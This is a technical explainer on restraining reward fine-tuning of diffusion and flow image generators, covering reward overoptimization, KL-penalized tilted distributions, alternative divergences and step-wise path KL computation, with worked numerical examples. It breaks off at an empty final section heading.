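# KL Regularization and Early Stopping for Reward Fine-Tuning of Diffusion and Flow Models

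## What reward fine-tuning does to an image generator, and why it needs a restraint

Diffusion and flow models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are neural networks that turn random noise into images in small steps. Developers first train them on an enormous collection of captioned pictures. The resulting base model reproduces the range of that collection, including its bad snapshots and garbled lettering. Many developers then add a second stage, reward fine-tuning, in which they adjust the network so that an automatic scorer rates its images higher. The scores do rise, but if training goes on long enough, the images get worse or become so alike that ten requests produce nearly the same image ten times.

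### From noise to image

Base training starts by spoiling pictures. A program takes an image x_0, draws a field of random noise x_T of the same size and blends the two. In rectified flow, the recipe behind many recent image models, the blend at time t is

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_T

so that t = 0 gives the clean image and t = 1 pure noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe the training target that goes with it. The network receives x_t, t and the prompt, and learns by least squares to predict the velocity v = x_T − x_0, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise.

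To generate an image, the sampler runs this process in reverse. It starts from pure noise at t = 1, computes the velocity, takes a short step against it and repeats until t = 0. For a pixel with a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, the blend at t = 0.5 is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. A step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4 adds 0.12 and gives 0.32, which exactly matches the blending formula at t = 0.4. A real network has no access to the clean value. At high noise, many different pictures could have produced the same blend, so the network predicts a kind of average over them and the sampler needs many short steps, 40 by default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

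Earlier diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, predict the noise itself. They mix a clean image x_0 with noise ε as x_t = a_t·x_0 + b_t·ε, where a_t shrinks and b_t grows as t rises. A noise prediction ε̂ then gives an estimate of the clean image, (x_t − b_t·ε̂)/a_t. The sampler in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) mixes this estimate with the predicted noise at the next, slightly lower noise level, and repeats this for 50 steps. A velocity prediction v carries the same information as a noise prediction, since in rectified flow x_t + (1 − t)·v estimates the noise and x_t − t·v estimates the image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces both views to a single evolution of probability from noise to data.

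In both of these samplers the starting noise alone determines the image. They are deterministic, or ODE samplers, after the ordinary differential equation that they solve in small steps. A stochastic sampler, or SDE sampler (for stochastic differential equation), also injects fresh noise on the way. For rectified flow, a step of size Δ toward the image becomes, in the form that Liu and colleagues derive,

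x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ·[v + (σ²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v)] + σ·√Δ·ε

where ε is new Gaussian noise and σ, the noise schedule, sets how much of it enters. The term with σ² removes a little extra of the estimated noise and so makes room for the new noise at the end of the formula. With σ = 0 both disappear and the ODE step remains. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) sets out how far the two agree: with an exact network and exact integration they draw from the same distribution of images, but their intermediate trajectories differ, and so does the way numerical error shows up. For fine-tuning the practical difference is that an SDE step is a draw from a Gaussian bell curve centered on the network's prediction. A training program can compute how probable that draw was and then make it more or less probable.

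### The score

A reward model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number. Most reward models are neural networks trained on human preferences. Annotators compare images made for the same prompt, and a pre-trained vision-language network such as CLIP learns to score the preferred ones higher. HPSv2 and PickScore were trained this way. Other rewards apply a rule. To teach a generator to write legible signs, Liu and colleagues run optical character recognition (OCR) on the image, count the letter edits needed to turn the output into the requested text, divide by the length of that text and subtract the result from 1. A sign that reads "GARD0" when the prompt asked for "GARDO" scores 0.8. For GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colors and positions, an object detector checks the image.

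Developers want to train on the gold signal, a careful human judgment of every image, but it is too expensive to collect during training. Training instead maximizes a proxy reward, which matches human judgment only loosely. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that preference models reach at most 65 to 70 percent accuracy on human choices they have not seen. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible structural faults. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The LAION aesthetic score did so in 84, and ImageReward, the best of the existing models, in 133.

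### Four families of methods

Policy-gradient methods treat each step of a stochastic sampler as an action. DDPO (Black et al., 2023) generates images, scores them and updates the weights to make the steps that produced high-scoring images more probable. DPOK (Fan, Watkins et al., 2023) adds a penalty for drifting from the base model, because a model trained on reward alone may overfit to it and lose abilities it started with.

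Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that scores each image relative to a group generated from the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each image's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 become about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Liu and colleagues applied GRPO to flow models by replacing the ODE sampler with the SDE sampler above, and raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 95 percent.

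If the reward model is differentiable, the generator can be trained by backpropagating through it. The reward's gradient gives the change in each pixel that would raise the score, and the chain rule carries this back into the generator's weights. ReFL scores a one-step guess at the final image from a random point late in sampling. DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, runs the sampler to the end, and the variants that need the least compute differentiate only the last step. On the LAION aesthetic score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

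Preference objectives such as Diffusion-DPO train on pairs of preferred and rejected images, without an explicit reward model. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) shows that their derivation still involves a reward, because it starts from the exact solution to the problem of maximizing a reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model.

### Overoptimization

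Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising but true quality or diversity falls. Much of the literature calls it reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) defines a proxy as hackable if some model that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the base model.

The artifacts that reward fine-tuning produces in images depend on the reward. Training on HPS tends to produce vivid backgrounds and oversaturated color. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes smooth, glossy or overexposed pictures that converge on one face, one style and one layout whatever the prompt. Training on OCR alone gives correct lettering on noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Hong and colleagues, working with Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model, found warped tennis rackets,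 duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head under every reward they tried. When Clark and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, the model drew an octopus with more than eight arms.

He et al. measured the damage by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO and no restraint, once on the OCR reward for 600 steps and once on GenEval for 2,000. They then scored the models with held-out rewards, which were not used in training. They measured diversity as the average distance between the features of images in a group.

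| Model | OCR | GenEval | Aesthetic | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 0.63 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Fine-tuned on OCR | 0.93 | 0.52 | 4.67 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Fine-tuned on GenEval | 0.60 | 0.95 | 4.80 | 6.73 | 15.6 |

Held-out rewards are imperfect measures too, but all five that He and colleagues applied fell after the OCR run, which a quirk in one of them would not explain. Image-quality scores can also hold up while the variety of the images collapses, as happened when Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty for leaving the base model.

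### Why pure reward maximization ends in one image

Jena and colleagues argue that this loss of variety follows from the objective. Suppose that training could choose any probability distribution p over images for a given prompt, and that it aimed only to maximize the average reward, ∫ p(x)·r(x) dx. This average cannot exceed r_max, the highest reward of any image, and it reaches r_max only when p gives no probability to images that score less. With three images that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, equal shares average 0.67, an even split between the two best averages 0.85, and the best image alone gives 0.9. The image that scores 0.8 may be nearly as good and quite different, but giving it any probability lowers the average below 0.9.

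The paper's proof uses a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. The multiplier must equal r_max, so p is zero wherever r(x) is below r_max. For each prompt, all the probability therefore falls on a single image. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, but Jena and colleagues assume that the reward has no broad flat top that would allow a varied mixture.

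The lemma assumes a model that can represent any distribution, including spikes. No real network can, and training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the lemma gives the direction of the pull but not how far a given run will go. Jena and colleagues saw severe collapse even with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to frozen weights. They also list DPO among the methods their proof covers. This is a mistake, because DPO starts from an objective that already contains a penalty for leaving the base model. The assumption about flat tops also matters. An OCR reward has a very broad one, because every image with the right lettering scores 1 whatever surrounds it. The lemma then allows a model to stay as varied as it was, so the drop in diversity in the OCR run must have another cause, presumably the way training moves through the possible models.

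Clark and colleagues took the collapse of their models as a sign of "deficiencies in existing rewards". Jena and colleagues disagree and argue that collapse is unavoidable under any reward. Their best evidence is an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which the models still collapsed when dropout switched off a random 95 percent of the aesthetic classifier at a time. Averaged over the random choices, the classifier with dropout is still a fixed reward with its own highest-scoring image.

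That conclusion is stronger than the lemma, which concerns how many images survive, not how good the survivor is. If r were the gold signal, the one remaining image would be the best possible image by human judgment. Users could reasonably complain that every image was the same, but they wouldn't see extra limbs unless the reward was wrong. Better rewards do help with such errors. When Hong and colleagues added to HPS a reward that detects structural faults, realism on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, though the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

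A reward can still encourage diversity to some extent, because the lemma covers only rewards that score one image at a time. He and colleagues gave extra weight to good images that differed from the rest of their group, and on the GenEval task their diversity measure was 24.95, compared with 19.98 without the extra weight. Clark and colleagues tried a cruder bonus for dissimilar images, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score.

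### Measuring the distance from the base model

The most common restraint adds a penalty to the objective for distance from the base model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q, this is the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x)). Suppose that for some prompt the base model draws a beach half the time and a mountain half the time, and the fine-tuned model draws the beach 90 percent of the time. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base is then 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be ln 2, about 0.69, if the fine-tuned model never drew the mountain, and zero if nothing had changed. The result depends on the order of the distributions. The usual penalty puts the fine-tuned model first, as in this example, while putting the base model first would give 0.51 in the 90 percent case.

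Real images vary continuously, so a distribution concentrated entirely on one image has infinite KL divergence from the base model. Any KL penalty, however small its weight, therefore rules out the exact collapse in the lemma. The optimum becomes the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward.

A KL penalty reduces the reward by a coefficient β times the divergence from the base model. When training computes this penalty step by step, the sampler's noise schedule determines whether it leads to the tilted distribution or a skewed version of it. Mixing in the original denoising loss keeps part of the training on real images. LoRA scaling shrinks the learned addition to the weights after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the base. Early stopping ends training, or returns to an earlier checkpoint, before the damage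 outweighs the gain, though *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this leaves the cause of the collapse in place.

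## The distribution a KL penalty aims for

Under a KL penalty, the best output distribution for a prompt is the base model's distribution, reweighted by a short formula. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), researchers first used the penalized objective on language models, under the names "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control".

### Deriving the tilted distribution

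Fix a prompt and let p(x) be the probability that the fine-tuned model draws image x. The objective is the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model:

J(p) = Σ p(x)·r(x) − β·Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/p_base(x))

The sums run over all images and become integrals when images vary continuously. The coefficient β is the increase in reward needed to offset one unit of divergence.

The reward r(x) equals β·ln(exp(r(x)/β)). Writing it that way puts everything under one sum:

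J(p) = −β·Σ p(x)·ln( p(x) / [p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

p*(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

The bracket is then Z·p*(x), and the objective becomes

J(p) = β·ln Z − β·KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and p* agree, so the best possible model is the tilted distribution p*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result with Lagrange multipliers. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) takes the tilted distribution as the goal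 for diffusion and flow models. In the Bayesian reading, the base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence and p* is the posterior.

Anil and colleagues describe a classical way to sample from p* without any training: draw an image from the base model, keep it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), and otherwise discard it. The kept images follow the tilted distribution p* exactly. The optimum therefore contains only images that the base model could have drawn, in different proportions. The method is rarely practical, because at small β it discards almost every image.

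As β grows, exp(r(x)/β) approaches 1 for every image and p* returns to the base model. As β shrinks toward zero, p* concentrates on the highest-scoring images that the base model can draw. If several tie, they keep their relative probabilities under the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two outputs that are equally likely under the base model and differ by 0.1 in reward. At β = 0.001, a common setting for language models, the better one becomes 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as the other. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward.

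### A worked example

Suppose the base model generates three kinds of image for a prompt. Plain images make up 90 percent and have a proxy reward of 0. Good images make up 9.9 percent and score 1. The remaining 0.1 percent have a glossy artifact that the reward model wrongly rewards, and they score 5. Human judges would give them 0, the same as the plain images.

At β = 1, tilting multiplies the weight of the glossy images by e^5, about 148, which raises it from 0.001 to 0.148. The weight of the good images rises from 0.099 to 0.269, and that of the plain ones stays at 0.9. The weights now total 1.318, so glossy images make up 0.148/1.318, or about 11 percent, of the tilted distribution. At β = 0.5, the multiplier for glossy images is e^10, about 22,000, and they make up 93 percent.

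| β | Plain | Good | Glossy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | 15% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 68% | 20% | 11% | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3% | 93% | 4.69 | 0.03 | 6.2 |

As β decreases, the true reward rises, peaks near β = 0.92 and then collapses, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Good images become more common than plain ones only at β = 0.45, when glossy images already make up about 97 percent of the output.

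The glossy images become more common than the plain images when β falls below 5/ln(900), or 0.74. This threshold depends much less on how rare the glossy images are than on the size of the reward model's error. If they were ten times rarer, the threshold would drop only to 0.55, but if their false reward were 10 instead of 5, it would double to 1.47. The penalty therefore only delays the effect of a large reward error until a lower β or a later training step, which a developer who keeps pushing for more reward will reach.

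Plain and good images have a proxy reward of at most 1, so a model with an average proxy reward of 3 must draw glossy images at least half the time, whatever penalty was used in training. This fits what Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) observed in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, where they trained image generators with and without a KL penalty. The penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs that reached comparable rewards showed similar hacking, such as missing backgrounds and recurring styles. Liang, Zhang and Yang conclude that KL "primarily changes the optimization timescale". Their comparison is qualitative, without held-out scores at matched reward, so it can't exclude a modest benefit.

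### What the formula guarantees

Dividing p* for one image by p* for another cancels Z. He and colleagues state the result as a proposition, which GX-Chen and colleagues had derived two months earlier:

p*(x1)/p*(x2) = [p_base(x1)/p_base(x2)] · exp((r(x1) − r(x2))/β)

A model that reaches the optimum has three guaranteed properties. First, any image with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability. This is weak protection for diffusion models, because they start from Gaussian noise and give nearly every image some tiny probability. Second, the odds between two images change by a factor of exactly exp(Δr/β), where Δr is their difference in reward. Third, if the reward runs from 0 to 1, as the OCR score does, no image can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model, which is about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

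Images with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to one another as in the base model, at every β. Among signs with perfect lettering, an optimally trained model would therefore have the same mix of styles and backgrounds as the base model's own correct signs. The noisy, blurred backgrounds that He and colleagues saw after unpenalized OCR training would become common only if the base model already tended to draw correct signs that way. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this property a defect, because a correct but unusual answer can never become more likely relative to a correct and common one.

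The formula does not guarantee that true quality improves. If the proxy reward is the gold signal plus an error, the odds between two images change by exp(Δgold/β) times exp(Δerror/β), and the penalty cannot separate the two factors. He et al. conclude that hacking arises where the proxy and the gold signal rank two images in opposite orders, and they apply their penalty only to images whose scores look suspicious. If the proxy ranks every pair correctly, tilting cannot lower the average true reward, so their conclusion holds for average quality. But tilting can still sharply reduce variety, because a proxy that exaggerates a small true difference will crowd out images that are almost as good.

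### Whether this direction of KL favors few modes

The usual order, with the fine-tuned model first, is called reverse KL, and textbooks describe it as mode-seeking. When a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, reverse KL places the curve on one peak, whereas forward KL, which swaps the order, spreads it over both. This difference could suggest that the choice of reverse KL causes the loss of diversity.

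GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook picture depends on a model too simple to represent both peaks. A flexible model that drives either divergence to zero reproduces both. They attribute missing modes to the target distribution, which has few modes when β is small or when the base odds are very unequal. In one simulation, two peaks had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log base probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The odds formula predicts that they swap ranks at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and in the trained distribution they did swap between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the reward term, with the KL penalty only opposing it.

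The argument is convincing for the optimum but less so for actual training runs. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Under an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up with a single answer. Most of these settled on 1, which the base model favored, but not all did. When rewards are equal, the tilted distribution keeps the base model's odds at any penalty strength, so it can't explain a run that ends on 2.

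*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a mechanism for collapse when a model cannot represent its target exactly. Training then favors the reachable model with the highest reward minus β times its KL from the base. Suppose one such model is varied, correct 98 percent of the time, and has a KL of 0.5, while another is narrow, correct 99 percent of the time, and has a KL of 5. The narrow model scores higher when 4.5β < 0.01, or β is below about 0.0022. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a related asymmetry in language-model training, where raising β reduced the reverse KL quickly but the forward KL much more slowly. The model could therefore have a low penalty while covering the base distribution poorly.

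Image generators probably fall between the flexible and the restricted case. The networks are large, but fine-tuning often trains only a LoRA adapter and stops long before the optimum. When He and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussian clusters, a large β kept the reward from rising and a small one caused severe mode collapse. This result is consistent with the explanation based on β, but it does not test the effect of the divergence's direction.

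Switching to forward KL does not solve the problem. Its optimum is β·p_base(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. Forward KL also loses the guarantee that the optimum excludes images the base model never generates. It does not directly penalize such images, so the optimum can include them if they have the highest reward of all.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A reward has a heavy tail under the base model if the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for such a reward, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Their construction slightly raises the probability of a very rare outcome with a very high score.

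For example, suppose the base model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, so it exceeds a million once in 10^18 draws. Raising this to once in 100,000 draws adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), the same change would give a KL divergence of about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, Z is infinite at every β, so no tilted distribution exists and the penalized objective has no maximum. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward while true quality has a light tail, the proxy reward can grow without limit while true quality stays at the base level.

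Image rewards do not strictly meet this condition, because they are bounded. OCR and GenEval scores stop at 1, and HPSv2 and PickScore are scaled cosine similarities, which also have a maximum. Learned scorers without an explicit cap are still bounded because their input pixels take a limited range of values. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about language models with finite inputs and ask instead whether rewards look heavy-tailed in practice. They tested two language reward models and found mostly light tails. An automated search for extreme inputs found little to exploit: a model that used the best input it found 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. I have no comparable measurement for image rewards.

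A reward with a maximum can still be unsafe if its range is large relative to β. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training raised the average HPSv2.1 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.175 to 0.364. For two images whose scores differ by that much, a β of 0.01 on the raw score would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring image over the other by about 160 million.

Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as β shrinks if it has no upper bound, quality and error both have light tails, and the error is independent of quality. This reassuring result also does not carry over to images, because image reward errors are not independent of quality. The artifact-heavy images that Hong and colleagues found have both high error and low quality. Kwa and colleagues show the effect of such dependence with an example in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution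 and the reward makes errors, with variance 4, only on outcomes whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then brings the average quality back to 0, the level of the base model.

### Other divergences

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with the χ² divergence, Σ p(x)²/p_base(x) − 1. KL grows with the logarithm of p/p_base, whereas χ² grows with the ratio itself and so punishes a large increase in a rare image far more. Their theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation ρ > 0 on the base model's samples, and that the new model draws nothing that the base model cannot. With gains measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base model,

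true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·[proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

In the three-kind example ρ is 0.88, so the proxy looks excellent on base samples. For the tilted model at β = 1, the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.102, and it actually rises by 0.105. At β = 0.5 the bound is negative, and the true reward falls.

With a χ² penalty, the optimal ratio p/p_base grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and is zero for low rewards. The next table compares penalties in the same example, with each coefficient set so that the average proxy reward is 0.77.

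| Penalty | Plain | Good | Glossy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68% | 20% | 11% |
| Forward KL | 76% | 10% | 13% |
| χ² | 35% | 62% | 3% |

The example favors χ² because its one large error is on a very rare kind of image. The χ² penalty for exploiting an error on common images would be much smaller. Using the bound also requires knowing ρ. Someone who labeled 500 base images by hand would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no glossy images, in which case they would measure a perfect correlation and conclude that no penalty was necessary.

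Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, unpenalized training 9.16, training with KL 16.81 and training with χ² 16.94. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.27 for KL, so the difference between KL and χ² is within the noise, but both did far better than unpenalized training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for Rényi divergences in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. This family includes KL as a limit and ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the reward finite under heavy tails where a KL budget does not. Their experiments are also on language models.

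All of these penalties are hard to apply to image generators in practice because they need the ratio p(x)/p_base(x) for a finished image. As Anil and colleagues point out, a diffusion model gives only the probabilities of its individual denoising steps. Training therefore usually penalizes the path KL, the divergence between whole denoising trajectories. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that training with this penalty has the tilted distribution as its optimum only under the right noise schedule.

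## Computing the KL divergence between two samplers step by step

A finished image has no simple probability under a diffusion sampler, because many trajectories lead from noise to the same image and its probability is the total over all of them. For a sampler with T steps, let x_T be the starting noise, x_{T−1} the state after one step, and so on down to the image x_0. Then

p_θ(x_0) = ∫ p(x_T)·p_θ(x_{T−1}|x_T)·…·p_θ(x_0|x_1) dx_1…dx_T

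where θ stands for the fine-tuned weights. Each factor is a simple Gaussian, but its mean comes from a neural network, so the integral has no closed form. Stable Diffusion 1.5 describes an image with 16,384 numbers, and with 50 steps the integral runs over more than 800,000 dimensions. For this reason Fan and colleagues penalized the path KL in DPOK, as an upper bound on the image-level KL, the divergence between the two models' finished images. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, describe the same substitution as typical practice three years later.

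### The DPOK bound

Any sampler's probability for a trajectory splits into the probability of the final image and the probability of the route, given that image. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the path KL splits too:

path KL = image-level KL + average KL between the two models' routes to the same image

The average is over images from the fine-tuned model and cannot be negative, so the path KL is at least as large as the image-level KL. Fan and colleagues get this inequality from the data-processing inequality, a general rule that discarding information (here, the intermediate states) cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Compared with the image-level KL, the path KL adds a penalty for reaching the same image through different intermediate states.

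The path KL is useful because it breaks up into steps. The probability of a trajectory is p(x_T) times the probability of each step given the state before it. Both models start from the same Gaussian noise, so p(x_T) cancels in the ratio, and the logarithm of the rest is a sum:

path KL = Σ_t E[ KL( p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t) ‖ p_base(x_{t−1}|x_t) ) ]

The expectation is over the states x_t that the fine-tuned sampler visits. A training program can estimate it by drawing a trajectory from the fine-tuned model, running both networks at every state along it, and summing the divergences between their predicted distributions for the next state.

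### The cost of one step

In DPOK both models use the same fixed noise variance σ² at each step, and training changes only the mean. Suppose the fine-tuned model draws x = μ_θ + σε from its Gaussian. The log-ratio of the two densities at x is

( ‖x − μ_base‖² − ‖x − μ_θ‖² ) / (2σ²) = ( ‖μ_θ − μ_base‖² + 2σ·ε·(μ_θ − μ_base) ) / (2σ²)

The noise ε averages to zero, which leaves

step KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_base‖² / (2σ²)

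For a model that predicts noise, the mean of the next state is (x_t − s_t·ε̂/b_t)/√(1 − s_t). The symbol b_t is the weight of the noise in x_t, and s_t is the share of fresh noise that the forward process mixes in at step t (papers usually write β_t, which would clash with the KL coefficient). Only the noise prediction ε̂ differs between the two models, so

step KL = s_t² / (2σ_t²·(1 − s_t)·b_t²) · ‖ε_θ − ε_base‖²

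The derivation for flow models starts from the stochastic sampling step of length Δ. Its mean is x_t − Δ·[v + (σ²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v)], and its variance is σ²Δ. At a given x_t, the terms without v are the same for both models. The means therefore differ by Δ·(1 + σ²(1 − t)/(2t)) times the difference in velocity. Squaring this and dividing by 2σ²Δ gives

step KL = (Δ/2)·( 1/σ + σ(1 − t)/(2t) )²·‖v_θ − v_base‖²

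Liu and colleagues give the same expression in *Flow-GRPO*. Their algebra works only if Δt is negative in the sampling step, which moves toward the image, and a positive length in the variance. The two formulas also agree numerically. With t = 0.5, σ = 1, Δ = 0.1 and a velocity difference of 0.2 in one dimension, the means differ by 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.03 and the variance is 0.1. The first formula gives 0.0009/0.2 = 0.0045, and the velocity formula gives 0.05 × 2.25 × 0.04 = 0.0045.

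Liu and colleagues set σ = a·√(t/(1 − t)), where a is a constant, which makes the weight on the velocity difference proportional to (1 − t)/t. The same change in velocity therefore adds 81 times as much to the KL divergence at t = 0.1, when the image is nearly finished, as at t = 0.9, when it is nearly all noise.

### The continuous-time version

With ever shorter steps the sum becomes an integral. Write the fine-tuned sampler's drift, its average direction of motion, as the base drift plus σ·u, where u is called the control. In a step of length Δ the control shifts the mean by σuΔ, the variance is σ²Δ, and the step KL is ½‖u‖²Δ. Adding up the steps gives

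path KL = E[ ∫ ½‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt ]

This holds exactly in continuous time by Girsanov's theorem, which describes how the probability of a random path changes when its drift changes. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues state the result for two samplers that start from the same noise sample. Averaging over the starting noise gives the full path KL, because both models draw it from the same distribution.

For a flow model, ‖u‖ is the bracket in the step formula times ‖v_θ − v_base‖. The bracket contains both 1/σ and σ, so for a given velocity change, adding noise to the sampler lowers ‖u‖ at first and then raises it. It rises because the sampler also removes estimated noise in proportion to σ², and that estimate depends on the velocity. The minimum is at σ² = 2t/(1 − t), where ½‖u‖² equals ((1 − t)/t)·‖v_θ − v_base‖². This choice of σ is the memoryless schedule, which makes the final image independent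 of the starting noise.

### A two-step example

A two-step sampler that generates a single number is simple enough to solve by hand, and it shows how far the bound can be from the image-level KL. The starting value x_2 has mean 0 and variance 1. Each step of the base model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and leaves the mean unchanged. Fine-tuning shifts the mean by 0.1 in each step.

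Each step adds 0.1²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.02 to the path KL, for a total of 0.04. The final outputs of both models have a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and their means differ by 0.2. The image-level KL is therefore 0.2²/(2 × 1.5), or about 0.013, a third of the path KL.

| Noise per step | Shift in first step | Shift in second step | Path KL | Image-level KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
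| 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.16 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 4 | 0.020 |
| 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | infinite | 0.020 |

If the second shift reverses the first, the two models produce exactly the same outputs, but the path KL is still 0.04. A KL penalty would then push the model to undo a change that no user could detect. Halving the noise per step quadruples the path KL to 0.16 but raises the image-level KL only from 0.013 to 0.018. A small path KL guarantees that the image distribution has barely moved, but a large one may come from the sampler's low noise.

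No choice of shifts could close the gap while keeping the final average at 0.2. In the base model, outputs that average 0.2 come from starting values that average 0.2/1.5, or about 0.13. The fine-tuned model's starting values must still average 0, so it takes different paths to those outputs than the base model does.

### The gradient term that DPOK omits

Fine-tuning changes the path KL in two ways. It changes how far the models disagree at a given state, and it changes which states the sampler visits. The exact gradient therefore has two parts:

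Σ_t E[ ∇KL_t ] + Σ_t E[ KL_t · Σ_{t'>t} ∇ ln p_θ(x_{t'−1}|x_{t'}) ]

KL_t is the step KL at x_t, and the steps with t' > t are the noisier steps before it. In the second part, each later step's divergence acts as a negative reward for the steps that led to it. DPOK keeps only the first part. Fan and colleagues report that training worked well without the sums over future steps, which were less efficient to compute.

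The missing part makes no difference in the two-step example above, where the divergence is the same at every state. It matters when the divergence varies between states. Suppose the base model's first step leads to state A or state B with equal probability. From A, the second step always gives an image with a reward of 0.5. From B, it gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. At β = 0.5, the tilted distribution reaches B 61 percent of the time, but training with DPOK's gradient would settle at 68 percent. In both cases, the model's second step from B has an average reward of 0.88 and a KL of 0.33 from the base model's second step. The exact gradient subtracts β times this KL from the 0.88 to get the value of going to B, but DPOK's gradient does not.

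Flow-GRPO has the same gap. Its penalty acts on each step separately, and the standardized score that sets how strongly a step is reinforced depends only on the final image. Even with exact step KLs, GRPO would therefore not maximize the reward minus β times the path KL. The error is small when β times the later divergence is small compared with the differences in reward, which may be why Fan and colleagues saw no harm.

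### Dropping the weights, and most of the steps

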